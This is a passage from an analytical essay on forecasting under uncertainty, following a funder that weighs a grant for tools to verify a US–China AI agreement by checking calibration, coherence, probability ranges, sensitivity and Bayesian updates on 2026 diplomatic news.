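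Most of the questions concerned facts, and people answered them quickly in a survey. Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition rather than careful analysis. The smaller set of 2,546 forecasts showed even more overconfidence, though those questions may have been harder. Other researchers had earlier examined 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found the analysts underconfident. An adviser who has spent a week on node B may be more like those analysts than like an officer answering a survey.

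Overconfident people move too far from the base rate, so a correction should move their estimates back towards it. At node B, the treaty count gives a base rate of 0.125, and moving 0.10 back towards that changes very little. Friedman advises treating a 10% chance as closer to 40%, which would raise the expected value of the grant from 0.5 units to 5. But that advice suits questions like those in the survey, where even the statements that officials thought very unlikely were true about a third of the time.

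The study also found another bias that could matter more. For 280 questions, Friedman gave half the officials a statement and the other half its opposite, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average probabilities should have added up to about 100%. They added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% on 244 of the 280 questions. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons a statement might be true than reasons it might be false.

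An excess of ten percentage points across two answers averages five points per answer. Subtracting five points from the 0.10 at node B would leave 0.05, and the funder would keep its money. The excess may well be smaller for an event that people already consider unlikely, so the funder should test its own advisers before making this correction.

### Whether training helps

Friedman also tested a remedy for overconfidence that took about two minutes. At the start of the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read an explanation of how overconfident earlier officials had been, with a calibration chart. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who didn't read it, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. They improved almost entirely by giving less extreme answers, and they still scored worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

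Longer training has produced larger gains. The Good Judgment Project, the team that won the IARPA tournament on world politics, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a course of no more than an hour on base rates, averaging, updating on new evidence and common biases. Over the four years from 2011 to 2015, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were better than those of the untrained by about 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations.

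Comparing the case with a reference class had the clearest link to accuracy of any principle in the course. A political science module that the team added later showed no such link. Forecasters who returned for another year did no better than newcomers with the same training, but forecasters who revised their forecasts on each question more often tended to be more accurate. This doesn't prove that revising helps, because keener forecasters probably revise more.

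An hour of training seems worthwhile for the funder's advisers. But the course improved forecasts on questions that mostly resolved within months, and nobody has shown that it does the same for events five years away. Training that mainly makes people more cautious could also worsen their estimates at node B if they learn to move every answer towards 50%.

### Testing for coherence

The funder can run some checks without waiting for outcomes. For example, it can copy Friedman's test by asking half of a group how likely an agreement is and the other half how likely it is that no agreement will be reached. Suppose the average answers are 0.14 and 0.94, which add up to 1.08. Dividing by the total turns the 0.14 into 0.13, while subtracting half the excess from each answer turns it into 0.10. Both results are above break-even at node B, so the funder doesn't have to choose between them.

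Another test is to compare the probabilities given for the same event by two different deadlines. An agreement by the end of 2035 can't be less likely than one by the end of 2031, because every agreement signed by the earlier date also counts for the later one. It helps to ask the two questions on separate pages, or to ask different people, because few advisers will contradict themselves when they see both at once.

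Conditional probabilities must also fit with unconditional ones. Suppose an adviser gives 0.5 to event A, 0.10 to an agreement if A happens, and 0.12 to an agreement whether or not A happens. Then:

0.12 = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.14

The adviser has implied that an agreement is more likely without the AI milestone than with it. That is possible, but more likely the adviser didn't really assume A when answering at node B.

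A person's expected future probability should also equal their current one. Suppose an adviser gives the agreement a probability of 0.10 today and sees a 40% chance that formal talks will open next year. The adviser says the probability would rise to 0.20 if talks open and stay at 0.10 if they don't. The expected future probability is then 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.14, so either today's number is too low or the adviser has overlooked that a year without talks should lower the probability.

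Coherent forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will revise their forecasts. The LEAP panel raised its expectations of AI's impact by 2040 between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and its superforecasters moved about twice as far as its experts. A single upward revision is not a sign of a mistake, but people who have raised their AI forecasts every year and expect to do so again should raise them now.

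If the adviser's numbers fail one of these tests, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Passing all the tests is only very weak evidence that the numbers are accurate.

### Watching near-term indicators

The AI Futures Project describes its method with *AI 2027* as writing down a detailed path for the future, waiting, measuring how fast events are moving along it, and then adjusting the rest of the path. For instance, a central version of its forecast put METR's 80% time horizon at about three working weeks by the end of 2026.

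The funder can do the same at node A. OpenAI's records of real research tasks implied a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling every five months. If that continues, the horizon should be about 12 hours in October 2027. If it is only 5 hours, the doubling time would be closer to ten months, and the trend would reach 500 hours in about 2033, well after the deadline. The funder needs to write down the 12-hour forecast now, because almost any result can seem expected once it is known.

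Such an indicator tests the forecaster only on the part of the path it covers. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether high scores mean AI can do the work. No benchmark result would show which of them was right.

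An indicator is therefore most useful when people with rival views predict different values for it. Even then, it may leave much of their disagreement unresolved. The AI Futures Project tracks research speed-ups, revenues, time horizons and other benchmarks, but expects that at the end of 2026 it will still be hard to say with high confidence whether AI will begin a rapid rise to superintelligence in 2027.

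Node B has no comparable trend, but the two governments would probably hold formal talks before signing anything, so an adviser could forecast whether talks will open by the end of 2027. A correct forecast would show some knowledge of the diplomacy, though talks often fail, and their outcome is harder to predict than their start.

### Predicting another group's forecasts

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgements and earn rewards for accuracy. This lets organisers score a forecast of a distant event within days.

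For node B, the funder could set up two panels that don't communicate and ask the members of each to predict the other's median answer. If the second panel's median is 0.08, an adviser on the first panel who predicted 0.09 has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who predicted 0.30 has a squared error of 0.048. When members can't coordinate, studying the evidence carefully is usually the best way to predict what another careful group will conclude. Advisers who expect to be scored may therefore work harder than they would on a question about 2031.

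However, the method rewards agreement even when it comes from a shared mistake. If both panels have read the same optimistic article about diplomacy, they will predict each other well and both be wrong. The method also gives no credit for knowledge that others lack. An adviser who has heard privately that talks are about to begin may believe the probability is 0.25, but would have to predict 0.08 to score well.

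In the 2022 tournament, the people most convinced of the risk from AI expected other participants' long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. Misjudging their peers may be a reason to examine their other judgements more closely, but it doesn't show that they misjudged AI.

The funder can limit these problems by asking each adviser for their own probability and a prediction of the other panel's median. It scores the prediction but uses the probability in the tree. If an adviser gives 0.25 and predicts 0.08, they know their view is unusual, and the funder can ask what the other panel has missed. If another adviser gives 0.25 for both, they may not know that most informed people disagree, and the funder can show them the other panel's reasons before asking again.

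## Whether evidence can be too thin for a single probability

Calibration checks cannot show that 0.10 is the right probability for an agreement by 2031. Some critics go further and say that nobody should act on a single probability for the largest questions about advanced AI.

### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI. They say that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by citing past cases, a theory or a track record, and that all three are missing for extinction from AI.

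Car insurers estimate risk from past cases. Their estimates might differ by 20% depending on which drivers they count, which is accurate enough to set a premium. For extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that extrapolating the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that this estimate would cover only today's systems.

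Astronomers can use theory to extrapolate from thousands of recorded small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

A forecaster could have an excellent track record and still greatly exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a number below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that F is better.

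The figure of a trillion depends heavily on the set-up. If F and G forecast the same events, luck affects both scores similarly, and roughly 80,000 forecasts would be enough. It takes even fewer to detect a forecaster who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events. If none of 300 such events happens, the 1% looks doubtful, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. But nobody has 300 resolved questions about catastrophes from AI, so the objection holds for extinction even though the arithmetic overstates it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that reciprocal scoring can make up for the lack of resolved questions, because forecasters can now copy the medians published after the 2022 tournament.

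They object to less than the title suggests. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A government is different because it has to justify a restriction, such as a limit on releasing open AI models, to the people it will burden. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones if the outcome is unambiguous and matters outside a test. Node A is a forecast of that kind, and the funder is spending its own money. Node B is closer to what they object to, though there is at least a record of similar treaties to draw on.

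### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn

Economists were having a version of this argument by 1921, when Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can know or measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes took a similar view in 1937, writing "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed a test of the distinction. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Given a choice between a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn, many people choose red. Given a choice between the same prize for "red or yellow" and for "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow".

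The first choice makes sense only if the probability of black is below one third, and the second only if it is above one third. No single probability fits both, so the choices break the consistency axioms that Savage used to derive subjective probabilities. These people seem to avoid whichever bet has unknown odds. A funder who shared their preference would choose a medical grant with a well-documented 3% chance of producing 50 units over the AI grant with an estimated 3% chance of producing the same amount.

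The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that tossing a coin removes the problem. Someone who bets on black if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails has exactly a one in three chance of winning, whatever the mix, so not knowing the mix is no reason to prefer red. That seems right for the urn, but it only works if the bettor can take either side. The funder can bet on an agreement by building the tools, but it has no grant that would help if there is no agreement.

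### What a refusal leaves undecided

A funder that withholds money because it won't assign a probability to node B is acting as if that probability were below the break-even value of 0.067. Friedman, Baker and colleagues make the same argument about foreign policy in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, saying that nobody can logically support an action without believing that its chance of success is high enough to justify the cost.

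Critics of probability estimates for AI risk also have to judge that risk on thin evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk.

This reply shows that the funder must place node B's probability above or below 0.067, but it doesn't show that 0.10 is a better answer than "somewhere above 0.067".

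Using words instead of a number doesn't avoid the judgement either. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. The general who wrote the report later said he had expected readers to understand "not too good".

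### What rounding costs

If the evidence on world politics supported only rough distinctions, replacing precise probabilities with rough ones would not reduce accuracy. It might even improve it by making overconfident forecasts less extreme. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions in the IARPA tournament. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores.

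Seven bins resemble the scales of phrases that US intelligence agencies use, from "remote" to "almost certain". Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which mean little more than "more likely than not". The table shows how much the median Brier score worsened.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
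| All | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their scores were so good. Their median score was 0.032, so a 10% loss is only about 0.003. Still, rounding did the most damage to the best forecasts. People with an hour's training were better at making fine distinctions, but education and numeracy made no noticeable difference.

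For the funder's grant, rounding would do more harm than these averages suggest. With seven bins, the probability of 0.10 at node B becomes 0.071, and the grant's expected value falls from 0.5 units to 0.07. With three bins, the probability becomes 0.167, and the expected value rises to 1.5. Three bins would also round an adviser's estimate of 0.02, which implies an expected loss of 0.7 units, to 0.167.

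The study doesn't show that the second digit in 0.10 is justified. Node B is similar in subject to many of the tournament's questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a given date. But forecasters made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Precision also helped on the longer-range questions, though all of them were resolved during the project, and node B may take five years to resolve.

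For forecasts below about 14%, where node B lies, rounding into seven bins worsened the superforecasters' median score by 32% but slightly improved the median score of all forecasters. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 bins, each nine percentage points wide. The funder's 0.10 is only about three percentage points above break-even, and the tournament provides no evidence that anyone can make distinctions that fine five years ahead.

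### A range, and a rule for using it

The funder could instead give node B a range, such as the 0.04 to 0.14 covered by the five advisers' final answers. With nodes A and C unchanged, the expected value of the grant would be between −0.4 and +1.1 units. The range for node B includes the break-even probability, so the funder also needs a rule for choosing, and the standard rules give different answers.

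| Rule | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | −0.4 for spending, 0 for keeping | Keep |
| Equal weight on best and worst cases | +0.35 for spending, 0 for keeping | Spend |
| Smallest possible regret | Spending could be worse by 0.4, keeping by 1.1 | Spend |
| Anything that is best at some probability in the range | Both qualify | Either |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule its standard form in 1989. The rule explains the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn, because the worst case for a bet on black is that the urn has no black balls. But it also lets a single pessimist overrule everyone else. If four advisers said 0.14 and one said 0.04, the funder would still keep its money.

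The worst-case rule also depends on how the funder describes the outcomes. Suppose the funder counts the 50 units as a loss if the agreement needs the tools and nobody has built them. Spending then costs 1 unit whatever happens, while keeping the money has an expected loss of up to 0.042 × 50, or 2.1 units. The rule now favours spending, even though the options differ in expected value by the same amount as before at every probability. The regret rule gives the same answer under both descriptions, which is a good reason to prefer it.

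Ranges can be combined across nodes by multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together, but the combined range widens quickly. Node A ran from 0.41 to 0.77, depending on how far the funder trusted METR's trend. If engineers put node C between 0.4 and 0.8, the joint probability runs from 0.007 to 0.086, a thirteenfold range. The true figure is at either end only if all three nodes are extreme in the same direction. A simulation like the one in *Dissolving AI Risk* would show how rarely that happens, but it needs a probability for every value within each range, which is more than the single probability the funder was refusing to give.

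Changing the grant may be easier than agreeing on a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Suppose the funder could design the tools so that domestic regulators would also use them, and that this use is worth 0.4 units with or without an agreement. The break-even probability at node B would then fall from 0.067 to 0.04, the lowest of the five advisers' answers, so every rule in the table would permit spending.

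### Tenfold bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors estimate a harmful scenario step by step, as Carlsmith did, and then assign the whole scenario a probability band whose upper end is usually ten times its lower end, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. They then use a table to combine this band with one of six levels of harm, which gives a risk level from 0 to 9.

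Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events suggest a precision that nobody has. Tenfold bands also distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, which would both fall in the lowest of seven equal bins. But the top band is very coarse, covering everything from 10% to 100%.

The funder can't decide whether to make the grant from the bands alone. The 0.10 at node B lies on the border between two of them. The funder should spend at any probability in the upper band. But the lower band runs from 0.01 to 0.10 and includes the break-even probability, so the grant could be worth anything from −0.85 to +0.5 units. Multiplying bands gives an even wider range. If A and C are in the top band and B is in the one below, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1. Assessors avoid this by estimating the steps first and choosing a band at the end, but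 this still requires a number for each step.

When a team still disagrees after discussion, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest well-justified estimate so as not to understate a risk. That is a sensible precaution when the event is a disaster. But the funder would benefit from the agreement at node B, so the same rule would select the most optimistic adviser's estimate there.

The method is better suited to deciding which dangers deserve attention first. In the conversion table, a global catastrophe gets the top risk level whether its probability is 2% or 60%, and for many purposes the right response may be the same. Assessors still need to choose a band carefully, and the examples meant to help them contain mistakes. The table puts the chance of throwing a double six three times in a row between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but it is actually about 1 in 47,000.

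### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes measures that separate randomness from ignorance. He describes a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

- One side in six definitely has a star, so the *belief* in a star is 1/6.
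- Two sides definitely don't, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6.
- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable *probability* is 1/3.

The probability of 1/3 depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who thought each hidden side equally likely to have a star or be blank would assign 5/12 instead. Belief and plausibility can be calculated without any assumption about the hidden sides.

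Lohn writes this as a triplet of the weight of evidence for an event, the weight of evidence against it, and the remaining ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. He calculates probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two.

Two experts can give the same probability with very different triplets. In Lohn's example, both put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.25. The first has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and claims to know everything relevant, while the second has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] and has almost no evidence either way. The plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second. Groups whose probabilities differ 250-fold could also have the same evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

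Suppose that at node B a historian of arms control gives [0.08, 0.72, 0.20] and a newcomer to the subject gives [0.01, 0.09, 0.90]. Both answers imply a probability of 0.10, so a form that asked only for a probability would record the two as agreeing. The historian's belief of 0.08 is above break-even, so the funder can spend without settling what the historian doesn't know. The newcomer's answer allows anything from 0.01 to 0.91, a range that includes values on both sides of break-even, so it can't support either choice.

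Lohn gives no decision rule for cases where the break-even value falls between belief and plausibility, so the funder would have to use one of the rules for ranges. He also warns that belief and plausibility are not always limits on a probability, especially after someone has combined the judgments of experts who disagree.

Lohn describes two rules for combining the judgments of independent experts. Both multiply the experts' weights and measure how much the experts contradict each other. Dempster's rule removes the contradiction and rescales what is left, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Lohn applies them to two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each expert's remaining weight is ignorance, the combined belief in a catastrophe is 0.32 under either rule. If the remaining weight is certainty of no catastrophe, the combined belief is 0.042 under Dempster's rule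 and 0.03 under Yager's.

Dempster's rule could easily mislead the funder. If two historians both give the triplet [0.08, 0.72, 0.20], the rule combines them into a belief of 0.04 and a plausibility of 0.09, because it counts their evidence against an agreement twice. Counting it twice is correct if they studied separate evidence, but they have probably read about the same treaties. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests a weighted geometric average, which would leave the historians' triplet unchanged.

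He offers no method for multiplying along a path, but if the evidence at each node is independent, the funder can multiply the beliefs together and the plausibilities together. Suppose the triplets are [0.3, 0.3, 0.4] at node A and [0.3, 0.2, 0.5] at node C, which match the tree's 0.5 and 0.6. With the historian's triplet at node B, the joint belief is 0.007 and the joint plausibility is 0.16. The break-even probability of 0.02 lies between them, so the grant is undecided again, although the historian's answer settled it when only node B had a triplet.

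An event that nobody has studied has a plausibility close to 1, because nobody has collected evidence against it. Lohn thinks large plausibility figures may prompt more aggressive policy on AI, but ignorance about almost anything would produce the same figures. He acknowledges that people may estimate belief and plausibility less accurately than probability because they have had less practice, and that the combination rules can give strange results.

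His two extra questions are still worth asking: how strong is the evidence that the event will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Asking them takes a minute and would have exposed the newcomer at node B. The funder can ask them and still use a probability in the tree.

### When to give a number and when to hold back

A point estimate is likely to mislead when an equally reasonable method would have put it on the other side of break-even. Extinction estimates that change several hundred thousandfold with the answer format are an extreme case. Node B is a milder one, since the treaty counts alone ranged from 0 to 0.38. Other warning signs are that the person who gave the number can't name any evidence for or against the event, or that readers start to quote the 0.10 without its range. People restricted by a decision are also entitled to reasons they can examine, which a number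 from an anonymous panel doesn't provide.

Refusing to give a number is misleading when the person refusing still recommends a course of action, because the recommendation depends on a probability that nobody can question. It is also misleading when people budget as if "nobody knows" meant zero, or when they use a word like "plausible" that could mean 2% or 60%. Another warning sign is demanding evidence from only one side. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons that forecasters might underestimate the risk from AI, because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That may be a fair principle for making law, but it isn't a reason to think the risk is low.

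## Using and revising the numbers in the decision

The funder has 0.10 at node B, with the advisers' range of 0.04 to 0.14 beside it. It can work out how exact each number in the tree has to be before spending more time on any of them.

### How exact each number has to be

The grant is worth making if 50 units times the joint probability exceeds the cost of 1 unit. Holding the other two nodes fixed gives the break-even probability at each node:

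break-even probability = cost ÷ (payoff × product of the other nodes)

With A at 0.5 and C at 0.6, the break-even probability of an agreement (node B) is 1 ÷ (50 × 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.067. The funder therefore only needs to know whether the probability is above 0.067. An adviser who can't choose between 0.09 and 0.12 may find that question much easier to answer.

To decide which number to work on most, the funder varies each one over its range while holding the others fixed, then ranks them by how much the grant's expected value changes. Decision analysts call this a sensitivity analysis. The table includes the payoff because the 50 units is also an estimate, and the funder thinks the true figure could be half or twice that.

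| Input | Value in the tree | Break-even | Range | Expected value over the range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 50 | 33 | 25 to 100 | −0.25 to +2.0 | 2.25 |
| Node B | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.04 to 0.14 | −0.4 to +1.1 | 1.5 |
| Node A | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 to 0.77 | +0.2 to +1.3 | 1.1 |
| Node C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to +1.0 | 1.0 |

The funder would spend the money at any value in node A's range, so more work on AI timelines would not change this decision, even though node A has the best data and attracts most of the public argument. The payoff matters more than any of the probabilities, but people who argue for weeks about a probability often accept a hasty guess for the payoff.

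Because the tree multiplies its inputs, raising any of them by a tenth has the same effect on the result. The ranking therefore depends entirely on how wide each input's range is relative to its central value. Node B's range covers five people's answers, while node A's covers two extreme readings of the trend data. A funder who asked five people about node A might get a wider range and a different ranking.

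Changing one input at a time can also miss losses that appear only when inputs change together. Setting node A to 0.41 is acceptable alone, and so is setting node C to 0.4, but the two changes together lower the joint probability to 0.016, and the grant loses money.

### Simulating the whole tree

A simulation like the one in *Dissolving AI Risk* varies all the nodes at once by drawing a value for each from its range. This produces a spread of joint probabilities instead of a single one.

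Because each node has only two possible values, the funder can list every result by hand. The chances below keep each node's average equal to its value in the tree.

| Node | Low value | High value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 (75% chance) | 0.77 (25%) | 0.5 |
| B | 0.04 (40%) | 0.14 (60%) | 0.10 |
| C | 0.4 (50%) | 0.8 (50%) | 0.6 |

If the nodes vary independently, there are eight combinations, with joint probabilities from 0.007 to 0.086. They average 0.03, as in the tree. There is a 35% chance that the joint probability is below break-even, in which case a better-informed funder would not have made the grant. The chance that the grant fails to pay off is a separate figure, 97%.

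The nodes may not vary independently. Someone who has underestimated how dramatic AI progress will be has probably set node A too low and may have done the same with node B, because more dramatic progress would alarm governments more. To link all three nodes completely, the program can draw one random number from 0 to 100 and give each node its low value if the number is below that node's percentage.

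| | Nodes independent | Nodes linked |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the lowest result, 0.007 | 15% | 40% |
| Chance of the highest result, 0.086 | 7.5% | 25% |
| Chance of being below break-even | 35% | 40% |
| Average joint probability | 0.030 | 0.038 |

The spread widens because a high value at one node no longer offsets a low value at another. The average also rises, for the same reason that averaging whole trees can give a higher result than averaging each node separately.

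Links can also be negative, for instance if faster AI progress helps someone else build the tools first. If A and C moved in opposite directions, the highest joint probability would be 0.046 instead of 0.086.

Running more draws doesn't fix a wrong assumption about these links. With 10,000 draws, the 35% would be accurate to about one percentage point, but only as a description of the ranges the funder entered. For a single small grant, the funder can base the decision on the average alone. The spread is more useful for deciding whether to pay for research first.

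### What a study is worth

Suppose the funder thinks node B depends mainly on whether Beijing would ever admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. If it would, the probability of an agreement is 0.25, and if not, 0.02. With weights of about 0.35 and 0.65, these average to 0.10. The funder could commission a study of whether Beijing would admit inspectors before it decides.

| Correct value at node B | Weight | Spend without a study | Decide after the study |
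|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | +2.75 | +2.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.65 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | +0.50 | +0.96 |

The study would raise the expected value from 0.50 to 0.96 units, so the funder should pay at most about 0.46 units for it, assuming the study is always right. All of the gain comes from the bad case, where the funder would learn to keep its money. If the lower possibility were 0.07 instead of 0.02, the funder would spend the money whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing. The value of information differs in this way from the informativeness of a question, which measures changes of mind whether or not they affect a choice.

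Real studies can be wrong. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, is worth only 0.17 units. One that is right two thirds of the time is worth nothing, because the expected value of spending would still be slightly above zero even after a discouraging report.

Waiting is another way to get information. If the funder could decide after learning the result at node A, it would spend the money only if A had happened, and the expected value would be 0.5 × (50 × 0.10 × 0.6 − 1), or 1.0. That is twice the value of spending now. But if the funder waits, somebody else may build the tools, or the funder may finish its own too late. If waiting lowered node C from 0.6 to 0.4, it would be worth no more than spending now.

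Sometimes an hour's thought is enough to revise a number. In an example from *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an expert first gives an event a 10% chance. The expert then estimates the probability of a related event, and of the original event with and without it. Combining these estimates gives 13%. The gap shows that the expert had not fully thought through the related event, but the new figure isn't necessarily better than the old one. The same was true of the adviser whose answers about formal talks implied 0.14 instead of 0.10. The essay recommends looking for the "dominant uncertainty", a related event that could easily go either way and would change the estimate a lot.

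### Updating the odds

When news arrives, Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. It is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this news if an agreement is coming ÷ chance of this news if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The funder already used one, without any news, when it adjusted the treaty count for the lack of a precedent. The probability of 0.10 at node B is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9. If a piece of news is twice as likely when an agreement is coming as when one isn't, the odds become 2 to 9, which is a probability of 0.18. The grant's expected value would rise from 0.5 units to 1.7.

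The funder can also work backwards to find out what news would change its decision. Node B breaks even at odds of 1 to 14. Moving there from the current odds of 1 to 9 takes a likelihood ratio of 9/14, or about 0.64, so the news would have to be about a third less likely in a world heading for an agreement than in one that isn't. Good news can't change the decision, because the funder already intends to spend.

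The probability at node B assumes that A has happened, so both probabilities in the ratio must assume it too. The funder should estimate how likely the news is if an AI system later does months of research and an agreement follows, and how likely it is if the system does that research but no agreement follows.

### The US–China AI dialogue

In September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI, which seems like the sort of news that should raise the probability at node B. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they had already held a first round that month as part of their trade talks. After President Trump met President Xi in Washington, the White House said that the dialogue would continue by November and that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"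 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that the White House did not explain which incidents would count. The two governments' descriptions of the dialogue, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits or inspection.

Trump had said a day earlier that he expected no moves towards guardrails on AI, and that China felt the same way (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The announcement didn't really contradict him, since a hotline doesn't restrict anyone's development of AI.

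On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the 27th as the date of the next round of talks. The date adds little to what the September announcement promised, so the funder should wait for the meeting's results before revising its probabilities.

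Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had already agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

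None of this meets the resolution criteria at node B. The Shenzhen understanding is unwritten, covers the use of AI rather than its development, and does not provide for inspections.

To update on the dialogue, the funder has to estimate how likely it was in each kind of world. An agreement by 2031 would almost certainly require talks at some point, but not necessarily by September 2026. Governments also hold many talks that lead nowhere. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* cites a Taiwanese analyst, Kuo Yu-jen, who thinks Beijing's goal in this year's summits was to "keep talking". If he is right, Beijing would have wanted the dialogue with or without an agreement in view. Three readers could reasonably come to different conclusions:

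| Reader | Chance of the dialogue if an agreement is coming | If it is not | Likelihood ratio | New node B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Funder | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Optimist | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.31 |

Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out what each of them should conclude from these estimates, but not to determine whose estimates are right. The likelihood ratio is also a judgement, made by the same person who chose the original 0.10, with the same hopes.

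Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963. It existed at the start of all three five-year periods in which they signed a treaty with on-site inspection, and at the start of nine of the 12 in which they did not, so the ratio is 1 ÷ (9/12), or 1.33. But node B's starting estimate used only the eight periods that began without a precedent. Among those, the hotline existed for the one success and four of the seven failures, which gives a ratio of 1.75. Both ratios are close to the funder's 1.5, but the second depends on a single success, so it is not firm evidence. The hotline was also 24 years old when the two countries signed their first treaty with on-site inspection.

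Some evidence points the other way. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). Washington had also tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips that week, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Even an agreement on preventing military accidents, a much older subject, has made slow progress (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). Trump's remarks in September and November express the same position, so the funder should count them once. They also matter less than they seem to, because he leaves office in January 2029 and node B runs to the end of 2031. The funder gives all this evidence together a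 ratio of 0.8.

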